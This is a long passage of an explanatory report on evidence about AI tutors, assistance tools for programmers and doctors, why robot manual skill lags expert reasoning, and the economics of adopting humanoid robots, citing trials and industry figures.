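Tutoring has been tested in far larger experiments, and three of them reached different results in 2026. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) tested a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online education charity Khan Academy, in Tennessee. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a study assistant at the University of Maryland and found that access to it lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course. The other details of the Maryland trial come from Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) and Playtech's *AI la facultate*.

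| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes | Pupils behind in maths, in 18 middle schools | 2,379 students of 30 instructors |
| Length | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| Setting | Teacher-led lessons, pupils in pairs | Daily remedial sessions | Optional, alongside courses |
| Use | 69% reached the planned 12 hours | Median pupil messaged the tutor on a third of practice days | About 15% ever used it |
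| Outcome measured | Outside examiners' maths test | School district's maths test | Final course grade |
| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 within the same courses |

The Sierra Leone gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, but the estimate is not very precise (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). The Maryland loss was 4.12 points out of 100 in comparisons between sections of the same course, and a statistically insignificant 2.88 points across the whole sample.

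The amount of use is an obvious explanation, and it fits Tennessee well. Almost every pupil there tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Pupils gained roughly as much per hour as other studies had found for Khan Academy practice without AI. In his reply, *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan instead stressed the estimated gain of 0.14 for pupils who took part for a full year. That figure is fair for the whole program, but most of the program was ordinary practice exercises, so it doesn't measure the AI tutor's effect.

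Low use can't explain the drop in grades at Maryland, because an unused tool should have no effect. If the assistant had lowered only its users' grades, they would have had to lose about 28 points out of 100 on average, which is hard to believe. The university's provost suggested that offering the assistant signalled that AI was acceptable and led students to use other chatbots. Students with access also seem to have gone to fewer office hours and spent less time with classmates. Some of the drop may be due to chance, because there were few instructors and the result was weaker for the whole sample.

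Getting people to use a tutor more doesn't reliably help either. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, ran two trials in the same econometrics course in Chile. Emails encouraging students to try an AI assistant raised reported use by 11 percentage points but didn't improve midterm marks. Before the final exam, other emails explained how to use the assistant as a tutor, for example by asking for practice questions and step-by-step feedback. These raised exam marks by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly on questions that required written reasoning.

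How pupils use AI seems to matter more than how much they use it. In Sierra Leone, pupils seldom asked for direct answers, and Gemini gave a full solution in about 2% of its messages. In Maryland, nearly three-quarters of requests were for answers, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. An earlier experiment in Turkey also supports this. According to The Hechinger Report's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* (2024), pupils who practised maths with ordinary ChatGPT later scored 17% worse than pupils who practised alone. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed the harm but added no benefit.

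But unrestricted access sometimes works better. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found that students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor performed 0.21 standard deviations better than those who had to read on their own first. The students would be paid for good exam results, so they had a reason to learn from the answers.

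Another possibility is that teachers need to design the tool's role. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, encouraged instructors to build whatever AI aids they thought would suit their own classes. The aids included coaches that asked questions and role-play with simulated clients. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their students. But the control classes got the AI a term later, and no class received a centrally designed tool, so the trial shows that these aids worked but not whether it mattered who designed them. Maryland's instructors had also chosen the course materials for their assistant.

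The support that an AI tool replaces may matter as much as any of this. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so a fluent tutor could add a lot to a lesson. Many of Tennessee's control pupils were already using adaptive maths software, and Maryland's students had lecturers, office hours and free chatbots. No trial has directly varied the support being replaced, but it would explain why similar tools helped most where pupils had the least other support.

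Weaker pupils gained much less from it. In Sierra Leone, a pupil who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while a pupil who started one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. Google's team suspects that poor reading and computer skills held weaker pupils back, so a tool that adapts to each pupil's level in mathematics may still fail those who can't easily read its replies.

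The wider evidence is moderately positive. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other studies, though the gain in its own experiment faded with time. When students work with the tutor, AI compares well with people. *StudentBench* (2026) gave AI and human tutors each student's mistakes on an early test for graduate-school applicants, and found equivalent gains. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025), human tutors checked every message that an AI drafted for 165 British pupils, and approved about three-quarters with little or no editing. These pupils did at least as well as those taught by human tutors alone.

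### Programmers and doctors

Most AI tools for work adapt only loosely to their users. A coding assistant responds to the programmer's code and requests, but it doesn't usually estimate how skilled or tired the programmer is. Trials of such tools are still the best evidence on what happens when capable people work with AI.

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, ran the best-known trial of AI coding assistance in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on familiar open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster. They had knowledge of their code that the models lacked, and they spent time writing requests, waiting for results and correcting them.

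METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggests this had changed. Programmers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although both confidence intervals included the possibility of no effect. METR considered the figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. AI is likely to save the most time on those tasks, so the true speed-up was probably larger. The models have also improved a great deal since then.

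The 2025 result is still good evidence that people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. Any study that relies on users' own estimates of time saved could contain the same error.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an OpenAI-based tool that read their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it found. They could ignore the signal, and most of the time the tool didn't interrupt them. Doctors who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better, so the reduction in errors did not lead to a detectable improvement in their health.

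### When a person makes the AI's answer worse

AI100's *SQ9. What are the most promising opportunities for AI?*, part of a long-running Stanford study of the field, noted in 2021 that teams of a person and an AI often failed to beat the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that such teams did worse on average than the better partner alone. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI at the task and lose when the AI was better. Working together hurt performance more on decisions than on creative work.

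In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors a set of written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, while those with only conventional references scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. The doctors often didn't accept its reasoning when it disagreed with theirs.

A little arithmetic shows how this can happen even with a conscientious reviewer. Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and w the share of its right answers that the person wrongly changes. The team's accuracy is

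a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

If an AI is right 90% of the time and a reviewer corrects half its errors, the review improves the results only if the reviewer changes fewer than one in 18 right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is right 99% of the time and the reviewer still corrects half its errors, the limit is one in 198. As the AI improves, the reviewer has to be much more selective about overruling it to avoid making the results worse.

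Human review can still be useful. Accuracy scores give every error the same weight, but a doctor who prevents one fatal mistake while introducing several trivial ones has done well. People may also have information the AI lacks, such as what a patient left off a form. A tool could help by estimating when its user is likely to be right and requesting a decision only then.

### Losing skill

Relying on an assistance tool can weaken the skill a person needs when the tool is unavailable. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and critics noted that the centres were performing many more examinations by the later period,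 so tiredness or a different mix of patients may account for some of the fall.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz, against 67% for those without. Those who asked the assistant for explanations did much better than those who had it write the code, a result similar to Gallegos's in Chile.

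The effect can also extend to people who never use the tool. The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes a Turkish trial of 193 teachers, some of whom got an AI assistant for preparing lessons. Their pupils found classes less interesting. Average exam results did not change, but pupils of the weaker teachers scored lower. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suspects that stronger teachers revise the AI's drafts while weaker ones use them as they are.

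Some loss of skill is harmless. Few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division, because a calculator is nearly always available and nearly always right. The loss matters when the tool can fail suddenly, or when people need the skill to notice the tool's mistakes. In aviation, pilots regularly fly by hand to keep up the skill. Assistance can also build skill. In Nairobi, the share of visits in which the tool initially raised a red signal fell from about 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid the errors it flagged.

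### A stage before autonomy, or a lasting product

In the 2000s, a chess player with an engine could beat a stronger engine playing alone, but engines improved until human advice mostly made their moves worse. Programming is also moving from assistance to autonomy, as tools that completed a line of code give way to agents that finish whole tasks while the programmer does something else. In both cases the user mainly wants the result, so they have little reason to stay involved once the machine is reliable enough.

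Automated insulin delivery systems measure blood sugar every few minutes, predict how it will change and adjust the dose. Users of most systems still have to announce meals, because food raises blood sugar faster than injected insulin lowers it.

A tutor, by contrast, can't do the learning for the student, and an exoskeleton that walked by itself would be no use to someone who wants to walk. Better AI improves these products without making the user unnecessary. Brain–computer copilots are a less clear case, because how much help the user wants may depend on the task. A paralysed person may be glad for a robot to fetch a drink on a single command, but may want to paint or play a game with as little help as possible.

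Driver assistance and full autonomy can last side by side. AI100 noted in 2021 that driver assistance was spreading through ordinary cars while self-driving cars developed slowly, and suggested that drivers might value sharing control. Waymo went straight to full autonomy after employees testing an early system on freeways trusted it so much that they stopped paying attention. Robotaxis have since begun operating commercially in some cities, while carmakers still sell lane-keeping and automatic braking to people who drive themselves.

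## Why expert reasoning advanced faster than manual skill

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude. In tests published two months earlier, Figure's household robot failed 44% of its attempts to fold towels, tidy toys and make beds in strangers' homes. Nearly all adults can do those chores, though very few could follow the proof. Roboticists noticed this kind of mismatch decades ago but still disagree about its cause. The cause matters for forecasts because some suggested obstacles could disappear within a few years, while others could last for decades.

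### Moravec's paradox

The mismatch is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described it in the 1980s. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled that early reasoning programs did about as well as first-year university students. In the early 1970s, the best programs for computers connected to cameras and robot arms took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991, two desk-sized computers could play chess at the level of the world's top 100 players if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was complex and unreliable.

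Moravec attributed the gap between reasoning and manual skill to evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain have become very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. On this view, people find picking up a cup easier than reasoning because they are extraordinarily good at the first and bad at the second. Moravec estimated that matching a whole brain would take ten trillion calculations a second.

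The explanation has not held up well, though the observation may still be right. A single modern AI chip performs far more than ten trillion calculations a second, so a shortage of computing power can't be the main obstacle any more. The theory also implies that older skills should be harder to build, yet robots learned to walk well before they learned to button a shirt, a much newer skill.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, from AI as Normal Technology, also questions the observation. Nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Some tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and some are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers find these less interesting, and ignoring them leaves tasks that seem easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse.

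This is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a law that predicts which task AI will master next. It doesn't explain away the gap between proofs and housework, since people have long wanted machines to do both. The essay, published in January 2026, also suggests that a lack of ways to check answers may limit AI reasoning. The following months fit that suggestion well, because AI's biggest advances came in mathematics, where a program can check a proof.

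### The 100,000-year data gap

People who expect the lag to last usually cite more practical obstacles than evolution. The best known is a shortage of data. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, cites an estimate by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-and-language model. Robots need video matched with movements, and the largest such dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, which had taken almost a year to collect. At that rate, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up.

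The rate of data collection has already changed. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, of recordings of people and machines handling real objects. The company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, and by the following spring it had half a million hours, or 57 years. At 10,000 hours a week, reaching 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years. If the weekly rate doubled every year, it would take a little over ten. Goldberg's arithmetic therefore shows how far behind robots were in 2025, but it does not reliably predict when they will catch up.

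Robots may also need much less data than language models. A ten-year-old has been awake for fewer than 60,000 hours and can already use a key, a fork and a pair of scissors. Children are born with abilities that evolved, but many robots also start with some abilities, because they use models that have already learned what keys and forks look like.

Goldberg expects general-purpose robots eventually, but he mainly proposes putting robots to work sooner and learning from what they do. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. To make the machines reliable enough to sell, the company combined learning with traditional engineering, such as explicit calculations of how the arm should move. Ambi's experience is good evidence that working fleets can produce data in bulk. But sorting packages teaches a robot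 very little about handling shirts, and Generalist found that the quality and variety of data mattered more than the amount.

Video of people is more varied. Goldberg doubted that it would help much soon, because exact three-dimensional movements are hard to recover from flat images. It has since helped a good deal, both in Figure's home trials and in *EgoScale*. *EgoScale* used only estimates of people's movements, so exact movements apparently weren't necessary.

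The evidence for simulation is more mixed. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained one controller on about 1,000 simulated robots with different bodies and two, four or six legs, and it worked on real robots without further training. Goldberg agrees that simulation works for walking and flying, but says it does not work for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

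### Do robots improve predictably with more data?

Language models improved in a fairly regular way as developers gave them more data, and this helped persuade companies to spend so much on them. Generalist reports a similar pattern for robots. It trained models on different amounts of its data, fine-tuned each on 16 sets of tasks, and measured how well they predicted the next movement in recordings they had not seen. The error followed a power law:

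L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here L is the error, D is the amount of general training data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−α). If α were 0.1, for example, each doubling would reduce the error by about 7%, and halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data. Progress that follows a power law can therefore be steady but require very large increases in data.

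Prediction error is also only an indirect measure of success. The Seoul team that operated on rabbits found that a model with slightly lower error could handle its instruments far less safely. Generalist partly addresses this problem with blind trials on real robots, in which more general training raised success rates. Success reached 99% in some cases, but only when the company added plenty of practice data for the particular task. Physical Intelligence's robots also did better in unfamiliar homes as the number of training homes grew.

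The developers ran these tests themselves, but several groups have found that more data helps, which makes it hard to argue that the data shortage is permanent. Nobody has shown that these gains continue up to the reliability a household would want. According to The Robot Report, Generalist acknowledges that some tasks need a success rate above 99% to be useful.

### The argument from touch

More data will not help much if the data leave out something essential, and Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that they leave out touch. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, for which engineers already had good ways to capture, store and transmit the information a person needs. Telephone engineers, for instance, had worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener must hear to understand the words. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play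 it back.

A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, even though she could see and still had feeling in the rest of her hand.

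The best reply is that robots have since done several jobs that seemed to need touch. Brooks cited his colleague Benjie Holson's list of household challenges as examples of tasks robots couldn't do. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots had turned a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras. The match experiment is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the woman did light the match. She was presumably not used to working with numb fingers, whereas a robot without touch can practise that way from the start.

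But the robots succeeded in only about half of their attempts at Holson's challenges, and a camera can't see an object starting to slip inside a closed grip. Holson had already pointed out that towels are an easy case, because a robot can see whether it has hold of the cloth and an error of a centimetre or more does no harm. The results show that robots with cameras can do such tasks without touch, but leave open whether they need touch to do them dependably. A good test would be to train the same robot on the same tasks with and without touch sensors and compare how often it fails.

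### Slow practice and permanent mistakes

If a robot needed a million 30-second attempts to learn a task, it would take 347 days working without a break, even if nobody had to reset the scene between attempts. The 200,000 simulated robots that Figure used to teach walking could make that many attempts in two and a half minutes at normal speed. Language models also practise in parallel, and failed proofs don't damage equipment.

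Developers reduce the amount of practice a robot needs by first training it on human demonstrations, so that it practices only to improve. Physical Intelligence's coffee-making and laundry robots show that this works for some tasks. A company with enough money can also speed up practice by buying more robots.

Permanent mistakes are harder to avoid, because a robot may have to break a few glasses to learn how hard it can squeeze one. But software agents can also do permanent damage, such as deleting a customer's files, and much of what a warehouse robot does is easy to undo. The risk of permanent mistakes is therefore a good reason to expect robots to handle towels before glassware, but a weaker reason to expect all robots to lag behind expert reasoning systems.

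### Drone racing

Physical work is not always harder for machines, and people no longer dominate every fast sport. In drone racing, pilots steer small aircraft through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. Early autonomous drones had an unfair advantage. IEEE Spectrum's *Superhuman Speed* describes one in Zurich that had no camera of its own and relied on 36 cameras around the hangar, which measured its position 400 times a second.

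*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that used only its own sensors and won several races against each of three human champions. Swift learned by trial and error in a simulator, which the team corrected with data from real flights.

In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won an international competition in Abu Dhabi, the first time an autonomous drone had beaten human champions at such an event, according to ESA (2025). Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that the drone flew two laps of an 11-gate course in 16.56 seconds with a single camera, reached 102 km/h, and beat the times of three former world champions. Its controller had practised "millions of tries" in a basic simulator that didn't generate pictures. A separate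 system estimated the drone's position from the camera images, so the controller only had to learn how to fly.

Human pilots can still beat AI drones. Dajani (2026) reports in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* that the South Korean champion Minchan Kim beat another team's AI drone in a best-of-nine final in January 2026. According to DroneDJ, they had won four races each when the drone clipped a gate in the last one. A 5–4 result is almost no evidence about which was better. It seems that AI drones can fly a course faster than the best pilots, but that races against an opponent are still close.

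### Table tennis

Table tennis is a better test of manual skill than drone racing, because the robot has to hit a spinning ball at a precise angle with very little time to react, while a racing drone has to avoid contact. *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players with an Autonomous Robot* (Duerr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) introduced Ace, a robot built by Sony AI. According to Science Japan, in April 2025 Ace beat three of five elite players who trained about 20 hours a week, but lost to both professionals it faced.

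A year later, Ace was beating professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists matches against eight professionals between February and April 2026, and Ace beat seven of them at least once. Four of the eight played without outside umpires. Among the other four, Ace won every match against Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the women's world rankings, and Miu Hirano, a former world number five. It won half its matches against one man and a third against another. Hirano guessed that Ace would rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men.

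Ace is not yet superhuman, since the best men would probably beat it. Most of its opponents had never played it before and might find weaknesses with practice, as Pelrine did with the Go program KataGo. But few people will ever play table tennis as well as Ace, while almost everyone can load a dishwasher.

Sony AI could train Ace in simulation because a rally involves only a few kinds of contact. The simulator has to model the ball's flight, its bounce on the table and its contact with the racket. The team wrote equations for each, and used data from real matches to train networks that correct the equations' errors. Hitting a ball back may need faster reactions than clearing a table, but it involves far less variety. The network that chooses Ace's shots has only about 4.5 million adjustable numbers. π0, Physical Intelligence's model that folds laundry, has roughly 700 times as many. Generalist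 found that models with a billion adjustable numbers soon stopped benefiting from more data on everyday handling.

### Two ways to acquire a skill

These sports suggest that progress depends more on whether a task is easy to simulate and score than on whether it is physical or mental. This explains the progress in chess, theorem proving and table tennis. It doesn't explain why language models write good reports, since no program can reliably score a report. The models learned mostly from the enormous amount of text people have written.

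AI seems to become skilled mainly by copying a large record of people doing the work or by practising cheaply against an automatic score. The table applies this idea to the evidence in earlier sections.

| Work | Large, usable record of people doing it | Cheap practice with an automatic score | AI compared with people in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Yes | Yes | Better than specialists on many stated problems |
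| Writing self-contained reports | Yes | Little | Often as good as professionals |
| Drone racing and table tennis | Little | Yes | Close to the best players, or faster |
| Folding towels | Growing | Little, because cloth is hard to simulate | Slower and less dependable |
| Cooking meals or wiring a PC | Little | Little | Worse than most untrained adults |

Manual skill lags mainly because most of it has rarely been recorded and is hard to simulate. People have written down their arguments for centuries, but until recently few had a reason to record how their hands moved while they cooked. If this explanation is right, the lag should shrink as companies collect more recordings.

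The explanation fits the few known cases partly because it was built from them. Researchers also choose problems that suit their methods, so the objection about unfair samples applies here as well. But the explanation's prediction differs from Brooks's. If robots mainly lack recordings, those with only cameras should keep getting more dependable at tasks such as inserting plugs and peeling fruit as the datasets grow. If they mainly lack touch, camera-only robots should keep getting better at handling towels but stop improving at inserting plugs.

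### Measuring different fields in hours

The lag is hard to measure when each field has its own tests. The research organisation METR has tried to put different fields on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. A model that succeeds at half of the programming jobs that take a skilled person an hour has a one-hour horizon, even if it finishes them in five minutes.

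To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software tests gave an average β of about 0.6. With that value and a horizon of one hour, a model would complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about 18 seconds. Epoch AI stresses that the length of task a model can handle depends on the reliability required. This is especially important for robots because factories and homes need success rates far above 50%.

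METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to other fields. In mathematics contests, science questions and programming, the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by mouse and keyboard were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. In one sample of failures at computer tasks, more than three-quarters included clicks in the wrong place. Those models often planned the task well but clicked inaccurately, even though they had no physical body to control and nothing they could break.

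Tesla's driver-assistance software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, while one that doubles every 20 months grows by about half. The driving figure measures something different, though, so the gap is weaker evidence than it seems that physical skills improve more slowly. METR took owners' reports of how long the car drove before a person had to take over, and multiplied the average by ln 2 to get the time it would last in half of all attempts. An average of 100 minutes gives a horizon of about 69 minutes.

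An hour of driving is many short tasks in a row, whereas an hour-long programming problem may require one long chain of connected decisions, so the driving figure measures reliability. METR also notes that owners may turn the system on only where they expect it to cope, and that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but doesn't publish the necessary data. The comparison also included 18 robot-arm tasks, but METR drew no conclusion from them about how fast robots are improving at handling objects.

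METR (2026) updated the software measure with new tasks and found the same long-run doubling time of 196 days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* again states that horizons in different fields probably vary by several orders of magnitude, and that the human completion times are closer to those of a new employee than to those of someone who knows the job well.

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* objects, more fundamentally, that different kinds of difficulty may have no common unit. Digging a canal by hand takes a very long time but little thought. Manual tasks are often short but difficult for robots, which may fail to plug in an awkward cable that a person can plug in within five seconds. The measure is also ambiguous for Dyna Robotics' napkin-folding robot, which worked for 24 hours without help. Its horizon could be a day or the few seconds a person needs to fold a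 napkin.

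## What drives and delays adoption

People adopt a robot, an expert system or an assistance tool only if they need the work done, can afford the system and have permission to use it. Much of the need is urgent, but it is often greatest where the technology is weakest or the buyers are poorest.

### The demand behind each kind of system

Employers often turn to robots because they can't find staff. In *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* (2025), the International Federation of Robotics names staff shortages as a key reason companies buy robots for professional services, and says ageing populations are raising demand for medical robots. Japan's health ministry expects the country to need about 2.72 million care workers in 2040, about 570,000 more than it had in 2022. The head of the robot maker Aitu told Xinhua that far more workers retire from or leave Chinese clothing factories each year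 than robots replace.

Dangerous work is a second source of demand. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5,283 deaths from injuries at work in 2023, 885 of them from falls, slips and trips. Robots that climb walls could prevent some of these deaths. Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) describes machines that grip a steel storage tank with magnets, grind its welds and test them for cracks. Their manufacturer says they finish a large tank in four days without scaffolding, while workers take at least 15.

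Armies want autonomy partly because an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its pilot. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, three times as many as the year before. The consultancy Deloitte says people still steer most drones, though software increasingly flies them to the target area.

Demand for expert systems comes from a shortage of specialists and the rising cost of research. The World Health Organization expects a global shortage of about 11 million health workers in 2030, mostly in poorer countries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated that keeping up the traditional pace of improvement in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A system that did even part of a researcher's job well would therefore be worth a lot.

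Demand for assistance tools comes partly from unmet need. UNESCO estimates that schools will need 44 million more teachers by 2030. The World Health Organization and UNICEF estimate that 2.5 billion people need at least one assistive product and that nearly a billion of them can't get it. Most of those people lack something simple, such as glasses, a hearing aid or a wheelchair, so the market for adaptive exoskeletons is much smaller than a billion people. Office workers are the easiest group to reach because they already have computers.

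### When a robot pays for itself

A factory usually judges a robot by its payback period, which is the price divided by the money it saves each year after running costs. The table uses invented but plausible figures for a $60,000 robot that costs $10,000 a year to run, in a factory that pays workers and supervisors $50,000 a year each.

| Case | Wages saved | Cost of supervision | Net saving a year | Payback |
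|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces one worker, no supervision | $50,000 | $0 | $40,000 | 1.5 years |
| One supervisor for every four robots | $50,000 | $12,500 | $27,500 | 2.2 years |
| One supervisor for every two robots | $50,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 | 4 years |
| One supervisor for every four robots, each doing 40% of a worker's output | $20,000 | $12,500 | −$2,500 | Never |

The robot in the last row loses money even if it is free. Leju's robots at the bearing factory worked at about the same speed.

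Aitu estimates that its clothing-factory robot could pay for itself in about 18 months, the same as the first row. The estimate comes from the seller, and the robots are still in production trials. The payback period also depends heavily on wages. Where wages are $15,000 a year, a $60,000 robot that costs $10,000 a year to run would save only $5,000 a year and take 12 years to pay for itself. To pay for itself in 18 months at that wage, a robot with running costs of $3,000 a year could cost no more than $18,000.

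Deloitte puts the average price of a humanoid for industrial use at $14,000 to $18,000. AgiBot's prices may be higher. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 at nearly $300 million, or about $31,000 for each of the 9,700 robots it shipped, though some of that may have come from services. For many jobs, the purchase price is therefore a smaller obstacle than the robots' slowness and the cost of supervising them.

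### Where the humanoids went

Manufacturers are building humanoid robots faster than customers are finding work for them. They made over 20,000 in 2025, compared with fewer than 2,000 in 2024, according to the market research firm Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026). About 10% of the robots built in 2025, or roughly 2,000, went into real-world use, up from dozens the year before. Most of these were in small trials that depended on subsidies, strategic investors or business partners. A heading in the announcement gives 10% as the growth in real-world use, but this seems to be a slip, since the text gives it as the share of robots built that year.

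The International Federation of Robotics' first count of humanoids gave a higher figure of about 7,000 sales in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). However, many buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted training data, and carmakers typically had fewer than a hundred robots in a plant, often fewer than ten.

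Production has continued to rise. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first six months, and Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) puts the firm's nine-month total at more than 38,000. But the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 in the first half, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), while a Chinese industry committee claimed more than 40,000 from China alone. The committee may have used a looser definition of a humanoid or of a shipment.

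Counterpoint found that more than 60% of the robots shipped in the first half went to entertainment, research or data collection. Another 19% greeted, guided or served customers, 13% went to factories and 5% to warehouses. Smart Analytics Global classed over 70% of shipments as "industrial and commercial". The two findings may be compatible, because "commercial" could include robots hired out to dance at shopping centres.

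According to Counterpoint, factories and warehouses received about 4,000 humanoids in six months. By comparison, factories installed more than 600,000 conventional industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). Vedomosti reports that growth in humanoids in the third quarter came mainly from service work. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in one Chinese chain of theme parks by the end of the year, and a project that puts Galbot's robots in pharmacies has moved from a trial to daily operation. Theme parks are a sensible early market because a robot's mistake there doesn't halt production.

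### Copying software and building machines

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users two months after its launch in November 2022. Those users already owned the phones and computers they needed, and OpenAI needed only some extra computing to serve each new one. Replacing a model is even quicker, since a company can load a better one onto the same servers overnight. The chips in those servers required factories and took years to build, but they can run any new model that fits on them.

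People can use some of an expert system's results without having access to the system. Once Claude had found the attack on HAWK, for example, cryptographers everywhere could use the result. A towel-folding robot, by contrast, has to fold every towel itself, and a hotel in another city needs another robot.

Each of those robots needs motors, gears, sensors and a battery, and someone has to deliver it, install it and repair it. AgiBot told Global Times that building a working prototype, designing it for mass production, and setting up supply chains and long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges". Replacement parts, such as a new knee joint, have to be physically delivered. A company without a spare robot may have to keep a person available to do the job when its robot breaks, which cancels much of the saving.

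Even very fast growth takes time to produce a large fleet. If manufacturers made 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled their output every year, the total produced would not pass five million, the number of industrial robots in use today, until 2032.

Assistance tools fall on both sides of this divide. A school with computers can start using an AI tutor within days, but an exoskeleton has to fit the wearer's body, and someone has to service it.

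### Arguments that adoption will be slow

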